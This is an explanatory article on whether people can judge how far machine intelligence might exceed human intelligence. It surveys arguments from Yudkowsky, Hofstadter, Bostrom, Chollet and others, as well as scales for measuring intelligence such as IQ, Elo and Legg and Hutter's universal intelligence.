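# Can people grasp how far machine intelligence may exceed their own?

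## The everyday scale of intelligence and the wide scale

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take thought when people do them, such as playing chess, translating, and proving theorems. Machines now do some of these things better than any person. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much further machines could go, and about whether people, who have spent their lives comparing humans with other humans, can judge the gap accurately before they encounter such machines.

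Much of the argument goes back to two drawings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, in the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. One is a horizontal line with "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. This everyday scale shows intelligence as it looks in ordinary life, where the only minds people deal with socially are human. The other line, the wide scale, has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues far past Einstein. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because, he argues, their brains have the same design and parts, and he adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart.

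A third line in the essay shows how some academics who discuss the technological enhancement of humans seem to picture the range of intelligence, according to the researcher Carl Shulman. Mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor, enhanced human and Einstein appear at even intervals. The line includes animals, but differences between people still take up most of it.

The best-known objection came from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He saw the wide scale at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* lists both him and Yudkowsky as speakers. According to Yudkowsky, Hofstadter looked at the diagram and said, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky doesn't report a reason for the remark. He says it astonished him, and he attributes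 his astonishment to having met planet-sized minds in science fiction at the age of twelve.

Hofstadter has since become far more worried about machines. In Kim's 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said that AI might soon be much more intelligent than people and become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". This is compatible with his 2006 objection, because machines may end up a long way beyond Einstein even if Einstein stands a long way from the least able human.

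The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another speaker at the summit, took up the picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot and Einstein are probably closer together than Einstein and a superintelligence. In a passage that the online library organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom writes that a dull and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" when seen from a less human point of view. In a 2015 talk, which Haas quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom compared the two scales and used the wide one to predict the pace of AI progress. He said AI would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. It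 would then pass the physicist Edward Witten "a few moments later", without stopping at human level.

These versions make different comparisons. Yudkowsky compares the gap between a village idiot and Einstein with the gap between a chimpanzee and a village idiot, so his claim is about minds below the human range. In the passage Brundage cites, Bostrom compares the first gap with the one between Einstein and a superintelligence, which lies above that range. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 essay in the same spirit, uses the gap between a village idiot and a mouse, which is an easier case to make because a mouse is further below people than a chimpanzee is.

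People who worry about superintelligence don't always space the line as Yudkowsky does. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an openly invented scale to explain how AI might race past human level, on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. The step from village idiot to Einstein is therefore 140 points, while the step from chimpanzee to village idiot is only 30, a spacing Hofstadter could have accepted. Both the numbers and the drawings are only illustrations, since none of the lines has a unit and whoever draws one chooses the spacing.

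### Three questions in one dispute

The dispute over where to put Einstein runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The human range is the span of performance on a stated task between a weak human performer and the best human. Hofstadter's remark in 2006 and Yudkowsky's remark about the chimpanzee are both answers to the question of how wide this range is compared with what lies below it.

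The gap above is the distance between the best human performance and what a machine achieves, or could achieve. It might be small even if Yudkowsky is right to place all humans close together on the wide scale. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that problems may grow exponentially harder and create a wall that human intelligence may face too. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to far more knowledge, but get little further. This doubt affects only the long empty stretch to the right of humans on the scale, not the left end. Bengio offered it as a guess and said that nobody knew enough to do better.

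Someone could be right about how far machine intelligence will exceed ours and still have no idea what such a mind would do, because the first is much easier to foresee. A weak chess player can know that a program will win, and even how often, without being able to find a single one of its moves. Similarly, *Plenty of Room Above Us* expresses confidence that superintelligent machines are possible, but includes the admission that its author is not smart enough to know how one would solve a given problem. The announcement of the 2006 summit, by contrast, came close to assuming that people cannot judge either distance in advance. It described the singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, as an "event horizon" past which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers.

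### What the words mean

Any answer depends on what the scale measures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. In practice, this means performance over many tasks, and somebody has to decide how much each task counts. They imagine a scoring model that sorts all mental work into types, gives each type a weight and returns a single number. They argue that a rival model with other weights would always be about as plausible and could give a very different result.

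The distances between minds on a scale of intelligence depend on how the tasks are weighted, as an example with invented numbers shows. There are only two tasks, conversation and theoretical physics, each scored from 0 to 100. A chimpanzee gets 5 for conversation and 0 for physics, the least able person 85 and 0, and Einstein 100 and 100. If conversation gets nine tenths of the weight, the totals are 4.5, 76.5 and 100. The step from the chimpanzee to the least able person is then 72 points, and the step from there to Einstein is 23.5, which is roughly Yudkowsky's drawing. If physics gets nine tenths of the weight instead, the same two steps are 8 and 91.5 points, which is Hofstadter's. The two men could therefore draw different scales without either being wrong about chimpanzees or Einstein.

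In the example, Einstein ranks higher under both weightings because he scores higher on each task. If one mind beats another at every task, it ranks higher under any weighting, and only the size of its lead is open to argument. On a single stated task, the problem of weights mostly goes away, but the problem of units remains, because ten points near the top of a test may represent more skill than ten points in the middle.

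A machine is superhuman at a task if it is better at it than every human, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. "Superintelligence" is a much stronger term, for a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically all intellectual work. Good (1965), a statistician who had been a colleague of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, described a similar idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

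Bostrom's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is a little looser than Good's. It requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", while Good's requires a machine to far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because both definitions require breadth, they mostly avoid the problem of how to weight different abilities, since a mind ahead of everyone at nearly everything would come first on almost any plausible scoring. But Good gives no unit for "far", and defining such a machine doesn't show that one is possible.

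### AI in December 2026

Present systems fit neither drawing well, because their abilities are uneven, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence", according to Bhatia (2026) in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one of its 2026 models, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. The model had already helped to settle long-open mathematical problems. Yet when Google DeepMind tested 18 models on simple everyday questions in November 2026, none was right every time, as Techkoll reported in *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). The best models solved almost every type of question at least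 once, so they lacked reliability more than ability. Models are also weak at judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These weaknesses may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

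Bostrom's image of AI as a train on a single track, passing the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot in that order, is hard to apply to a system with uneven abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, expect AI systems to acquire a broad range of abilities without ever being humanlike overall. A machine that helps to solve open problems in mathematics but gets easy questions wrong has no single position on the track, though it can still be placed on a scale for each task. The questions about the human range and the gap above it can therefore still be answered task by task.

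### Which evidence bears on which question

The most direct evidence for the width of the human range comes from comparing animals with people, and people with one another. The history of machines adds an indirect measure, the crossing time, which is the number of years machines took to go from the bottom of the human range to above its top on a task. Bostrom predicts short crossing times when he writes "few moments later". But crossing time is width divided by speed, so a short one can mean either that the human range is narrow or that progress is fast. Comparing it with the time machines took to reach the bottom of the range helps separate the two. If machines took thirty years to get from a beginner program to the weakest human player and three more to pass the champion, and improved at a steady pace throughout, the human range would be a tenth as wide as the stretch below it. The assumption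 of a steady pace is doubtful, because funding and computing power may increase sharply just as machines start to become useful.

Evidence about how far machines could surpass humans comes from theoretical arguments about the limits of brains and computers, and from tasks on which machines have already passed the best human and kept improving. The gap can be measured on those tasks, but each measurement is a minimum, since the machine may improve further, and applies only to its own task. How far programs have surpassed chess champions does not establish how far a machine could surpass the best physicist or diplomat.

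Whether people can judge these distances in advance is partly a theoretical question, since a lesser mind may be unable in principle to judge a greater one. The rest is a question about people, which psychologists and forecasters can study before a superintelligence exists. They can ask volunteers to predict which tasks a machine will fail, or score old forecasts against what happened. Experts who lost to machines in their own field have described what they understood of the machine's play. Fiction is also relevant as a source of expectations, though not as evidence about machines. Of these sources, dated numerical forecasts offer the cleanest test, because the forecasters did not yet know the answer.

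## Theoretical arguments about the size of the gap

The wide scale summarises an argument about brains and hardware, which Yudkowsky has made in several essays. It has four steps:

1. All human brains share one design, so people differ little from one another as designs.
2. Evolution produced that design recently, and not for science or engineering, so it is unlikely to be the best design possible.
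3. Hardware other than neurons permits far more speed, size and memory.
4. The space above the best human mind is therefore large.

Yudkowsky defends the first step with genetics in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. Suppose a complex mental ability needs ten parts, and each part occurs in half the population. Then only one person in 1,024 has all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly everyone already has, so nobody is born with a mental faculty that other people lack. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

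### Similar design, different performance

People with almost the same design can still perform very differently. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts gives the example of runners. Their bodies are nearly identical, yet the fastest run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast.

Katja Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the smartest people may have the same basic design as everyone else, in better working order. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic can fix one in an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. Someone inventing a car from scratch might match the crawling ones and still be two centuries away from matching the fast ones. Grace adds that a dead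 person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI passed the level of dead people long ago without being about to overtake living ones.

Harmful mutations could help explain why people differ in intelligence. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them, and the balance between the two affects how much people vary. This process would produce a spread of ability whether better minds were easy or hard to design. The similarity of human brains therefore gives little support to Bostrom's prediction that machines will pass from village idiot to genius in moments.

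This objection doesn't refute Step 4, because the size of the gap above humans doesn't depend on how widely human intelligence varies. The shared design does support a more modest point, which Yudkowsky makes against people who treat the cleverest humans as evidence of a limit. If everyone who has ever lived shares one design, even the cleverest of them reveal little about what other designs could do. Similarly, the limits of the smartest chimpanzee wouldn't have shown that no primate would ever walk on the Moon.

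### Is the brain near an optimum?

The second step rests on what the brain evolved to do. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that people are adapted to hunting on the savanna and arguing over shares of the meat, and that they do physics by improvising with the same brain. His example of how inefficient this is is that a person with trillions of synapses needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

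Anatomy also limited the brain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the example of the birth canal, which can widen only so far before it hinders upright walking. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on whether biological trade-offs apply to machines, adds limits on energy, heat and neuron size. Small, densely packed neurons seem to help process complex information because signals travel shorter distances, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they start to misfire at random. Engineers who can fill a warehouse with hardware and power it don't face these particular limits.

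A brain can be bad at multiplication, though, and still be close to the best possible learner. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, holds roughly this view. In a post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. Such a ratio has an optimum, and improvement near it is like "making the ball rounder". By Towell's account, Chollet believes that humans are close to that optimum, and that notebooks, databases and calculators give people most of the extra memory and speed that machines have.

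Towell supports this view with scores on ARC, Chollet's own puzzle test, on which people got about 85% and AI systems did much worse. Those scores are out of date, since GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on a later test in the series. But a high score doesn't refute Chollet, because his ratio also takes into account how much experience a mind needs, and AI models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

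Towell's own objection concerns working memory, the few items a person can consider at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person still has to relate them a few at a time and may never see a pattern that involves all of them. He gives the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists with supercomputers had tried and failed for decades to solve that problem. If Towell is right, people could be near the optimum at learning from few examples and far below it at handling many variables together.

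### What other hardware permits

The usual figures for the third step come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts reprints the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of basic components | about 200 cycles a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
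| Largest size if a signal must cross and return within 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about a dwarf planet |
| Number of components | somewhat under 100 billion neurons | as many as people can build, power and connect |
| Working memory | four or five chunks | can be much larger, though the two are not directly comparable |
| Copying | slow, and each child starts without its parents' knowledge | fast and exact, with all skills intact |

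Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. A signal that must cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds has 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres a second, it travels 60 centimetres in that time, so a spherical brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres.

These figures compare components, which alone don't determine how fast or able a mind is. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running a great many of them in parallel. A larger brain isn't enough for greater intelligence either, since a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as a person's. MIRI also concedes that computers use energy far less efficiently than brains do.

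Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, try to estimate how much of the speed advantage would carry over to thinking. Their calculation is in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that the fastest neurons fire 100 times a second and that a transistor switches a billion or more times a second. If imitating one firing took 1,000 switches in sequence, the machine could still imitate a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

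Yudkowsky and Soares consider the allowance of 1,000 generous, but it covers only the signal a neuron sends. It leaves out the process that determines whether the neuron fires, and they say only that they would be surprised if this needed well over a thousand switches in sequence. The result also assumes a program that can do human-style thinking. It is an estimate of what physics allows, not of how soon anyone could build such a machine.

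### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three ways a mind could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take.

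Speed is the easiest difference to quantify. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-hour afternoon contains 40,000 hours of thought, or about twenty years of full-time work. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a mind that writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost frozen to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, and a person who took six seconds to answer a question would keep it waiting for nearly seventeen hours of its own time.

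Now suppose the mind belongs to a biologist whose project takes a year, with ten months for reading, thinking and writing and two months for cells to grow. (The numbers are invented.) At 10,000 times the speed, the ten months shrink to under an hour, but the cells still need two months. The whole project goes only about six times faster, and thinking even faster would save less than an hour more. A faster thinker might choose a better experiment or find a way to do without one, but that depends on how well it thinks. Yudkowsky allows for such losses in his reply to Chollet, where he supposes that speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold might speed up their field only fiftyfold.

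Thinking faster also does not give a mind new abilities. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), adapting a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

A collective does best on work that divides into independent parts. The reading-group guide compares how quickly one person sped up tenfold and ten people at normal speed would find a fact on the internet. The fast person finds it ten times sooner than an ordinary person would, but the ten people find it only a little sooner. Human groups also lose a lot in communication. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Digital minds might lose less. Bostrom expects that a billion copies of a program could pool everything any of them had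 learned in the past hour. Such a collective could outgrow any human organisation even if none of its members were cleverer than a person.

Quality is the hardest to picture, and it matters most to the wide scale because the step from chimpanzee to human is mainly a step in quality. Bostrom makes it more concrete by comparing sight with geometry. Recognising a chair takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A textbook geometry problem feels hard because the brain has to use slow general reasoning. A mind with dedicated machinery for engineering or programming might find a good design as easily as people see a chair. Nobody can say by what factor that would exceed human engineering, and the guide similarly says it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a number.

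### Can one mind be better at everything?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of a line with humans at one point and machines further along. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also expects trade-offs. He thinks no single mind will outdo people at everything, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

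*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that one mind can be ahead of another on every dimension of intelligence, even if there are many. It uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than its author, because the professional is better at each of these skills. Because intelligence has many dimensions, though, machines would pull ahead gradually, on one dimension after another.

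It is harder to settle whether trade-offs would keep a machine from surpassing people in every mental ability. *There are no free lunches* points out that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, which is not what one would expect if each came at the expense of the others. It also argues that a machine can give up abilities that only a living body needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly agree with Kelly. They think systems with superhuman strengths and some subhuman weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything, because machines and brains work so differently. Even so, the gap could be enormous on the tasks where machines are ahead.

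### Bodies, culture and experience

Chollet argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky replied to in 2017, that a mind's intelligence depends on its body, its surroundings and the culture that raised it, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. He also argued that if brains were what counted, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and gain exceptional power, but most do not.

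He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a coin of unknown bias. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip is heads. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. A person is more general still. If heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, a person notices the pattern, while Laplace's rule only comes to estimate the probability of heads as about one third. Some minds are more general than others because patterns in the actual world tend to continue. If every sequence were equally likely, neither learning a bias nor noticing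 a pattern would help.

The coin also shows that a task can have a ceiling, a level of performance that no mind can exceed. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and is otherwise random, Laplace's rule comes close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and after that even a superintelligence could hardly do better. How far a mind can exceed humans therefore depends on the task as well as on the mind.

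Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience but denies that it needs a lot. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It surpassed all human players in three days, although no person could reinvent the game's strategy alone. He adds that Chollet's reasoning would also falsely imply that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees have bodies and surroundings too.

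The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reply to the claim that context limits intelligence to near human level. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. Medicine and diplomacy have no such simulator, so experience there may come only as fast as patients recover or governments reply. Kelly calls the neglect of this problem "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress.

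### Physical and mathematical limits

Matthew Fox (2024) writes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. Brains are physical objects, so they face the same limits, and neither limit puts maximum intelligence anywhere near human level.

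Walsh also points to limits from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If a problem with *n* yes-or-no choices can be solved only by trying every combination, it takes 2ⁿ trials. A computer that can handle 40 choices in an hour could handle only about 60 if it were a million times faster, because twenty more choices multiply the work by about a million. On such problems, much faster hardware improves results only slightly. Walsh grants that this is the worst case and that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well enough in practice. But the shortcuts also have limits, and he expects that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems well.

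A limit on intelligence itself, just above the best humans, would do the most damage to the case for a wide scale. Kelly asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum or just below it. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but no more reason to think that a limit must be far above it. Defenders of the wide scale can't prove that any limit is far above human intelligence, but the hardware comparison makes it implausible that a brain with slow components, small enough to pass through a birth canal, is the best thinker physics permits.

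### Diminishing returns

Even if the maximum is very high, each step towards it may cost more than the last. Walsh gives a simple version. Suppose a machine has intelligence 1, its first redesign adds a half, and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …,

which never exceeds 2, however many redesigns follow. If each redesign instead multiplied intelligence by one and a half, ten of them would bring it to about 58. The two machines make the same first gain, so the first redesign would not show which kind of growth had begun.

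Yudkowsky agrees that this is the central issue. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter a mind gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. He argues that the returns to larger brains were increasing, because our ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years. At best this is evidence about returns up to human level, and it can't rule out a sharp decline soon afterwards.

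*intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less abrupt decline. It equates the range of human IQ, about 90 points between very low and very high scorers, with a factor of nearly 100 in the computation used to train an AI. If that is right, each further 45 points would require ten times as much computation. A millionfold increase would then add 270 points, three times the human range, but an "IQ of 3000" would take more than sixty successive tenfold increases, and the post calls such figures highly implausible. IQ tests only compare people with other people, so it's unclear what a score hundreds of points above the best human would mean. Still, the calculation describes a possibility that the drawings leave out, in which machines go well beyond Einstein but each further step requires vastly more computation than the last.

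The philosopher David Thorstad has also used diminishing returns to argue against the singularity hypothesis, a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because the hypothesis is about speed as well as the size of the gap, somebody can reject it and still expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans after decades of expensive work. Walsh, for example, calls runaway growth improbable, but predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. He also pointed out then that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had not improved itself. That is less reassuring now, because the METR study of 2026 found that models are rapidly getting better at the tasks of AI research, though it doesn't measure whether the returns diminish.

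Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the diminishing returns argument by saying that a small gap may be enough. They argue that human groups have repeatedly dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, and give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered. Disease and local allies also helped the Spanish a great deal, so those advantages alone don't explain the conquest. More importantly, the example concerns what an advantage can achieve rather than how large it is, because if a slight lead is enough to win a war, winning is poor evidence that the lead was large.

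### How far above?

People who expect superintelligence have recently written with confidence that AI will surpass humans, but they are vague about how far. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in the title of their supplement with "Very smart." MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, but they don't quantify "far" either. They extrapolate from recent progress. The best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates.

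The claim that machines could exceed humans at all needs much weaker assumptions than these forecasts do. If a machine can do what the best human mind does, then many faster copies of it that never tire and share what they learn would accomplish more than that person could. It's hard to see what law of nature would allow the original machine but forbid these improvements, though one can doubt that anybody will build such a machine. The argument gives a lower bound on the gap, mostly in speed and number of copies, and doesn't show how much better the quality of thought could become.

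*Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on the website Idle Words that criticises Bostrom's book, compares human minds to cheetahs. Before there were engines, a person who met a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster, but evolution had no direct path to a motorcycle. Despite being a sceptic, the speaker sees no reason to think that humans are near the natural limit that intelligence probably has. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a human or sixty thousand times as smart, and the talk calls this "an empirical question that we don't know how to answer".

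## Measuring animals, people and machines on one scale

To say that a mind is twice as smart as a human, or sixty thousand times as smart, we first have to choose a unit of intelligence that allows multiplication. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons they support. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies his classification to AI.

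An ordinal scale only ranks. The finishing order of a race shows who beat whom, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, time or temperature in kelvin, also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. In kelvin, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, a difference of less than 4%.

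A score of zero on a test rarely means zero ability. AI Impacts mentions a round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Those who scored zero had some mathematical ability, but the problems were too hard to measure it, so the winner's score can't be expressed as a multiple of theirs.

### IQ

IQ scores are based on ranks, so equal gaps in score don't necessarily mean equal gaps in ability. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone with a score of 130 did better than about 98% of people. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. Neither percentage measures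 how much more the higher scorer can do. If everyone's reasoning improved greatly, the average would return to 100 once test makers ranked a new sample.

IQ therefore can't measure how far an ability lies outside the human range. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would mean being the best of roughly 10⁴⁰ people, far more than will ever exist. A mouse would rank below everyone who can take the test, whether it was slightly or vastly less able than they are. Similarly, any machine that beats everyone gets the top rank, however large its lead. Brain size has a true zero and applies to mice, but it doesn't measure ability.

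A machine can answer the questions on an IQ test, and its score shows which people it matches on that test. But psychologists chose the questions because people who do well on them tend to do well at many other things, and this may not be true of machines.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players use, come from the results of games. If a player is *L* points ahead of an opponent, the expected score per game is

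*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*L*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91% and a lead of 800 gives 99%. After each game, both ratings move a little towards values that would have predicted the result better.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. The steps are equal in the sense that each 400-point increase in a player's lead multiplies the ratio of their expected score to their opponent's by ten.

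Elo can compare people with machines from game results alone, but only if they belong to one pool of players who play each other. In *Giraffe*, a master's thesis about a chess program that taught itself, Lai (2015) notes that computers and officially rated humans had played too few games against each other to connect their pools accurately, although estimates put the best programs above 3,200 when the world champion had 2,853.

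When the gap in strength is large, playing more games is a slow way to measure it. A person can expect to score one point in 100 games against an opponent rated 800 points higher, and one in 1,000 against an opponent rated 1,200 points higher, so losing the first 100 games is consistent with either gap. Games against players of intermediate strength could help estimate the gap, but this method assumes that success against one kind of opponent predicts success against another.

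Elo also can't measure ability above a game's ceiling. At noughts and crosses, a careful child draws every game against a perfect player, so the child and a superintelligence that played only each other would end up with the same rating. A 500-point gap in one game therefore can't be compared with a 500-point gap in another.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without reference to people or to any particular game. Their formula covers anything that acts in an environment and receives rewards:

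Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over all environments μ.

Here π is the person, animal or program being measured, and μ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation with rules that a computer can follow. *V* is the total reward that π can expect in μ, between 0 and 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

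There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more because they consider preferring simple explanations part of intelligence. Most people, for example, continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, and nobody would call that the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for Legg and Hutter's formula.

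The weighting gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher.

However, nobody can calculate the scores exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever, and no general method can identify which ones will. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

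The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would do very well. Translating programs from one reference machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but even 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple.

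Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the most general available, covers everything from a random agent to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score but that no computer could run. They couldn't say where people would fall on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and they wondered whether people would do very well compared with some learning programs.

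Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built a related test that can be run in practice. The test-taker sees the beginning of a sequence and has to continue it. For example, "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" continues with Albania, because the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The reference machine is a small language model. A question's difficulty is the size, in bits of information, of the smallest hint that leads this model to the answer, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model then takes. Another model searches for small hints, so the measured difficulty is an estimate. The scale starts from zero, and each extra bit doubles the searching that the question may require.

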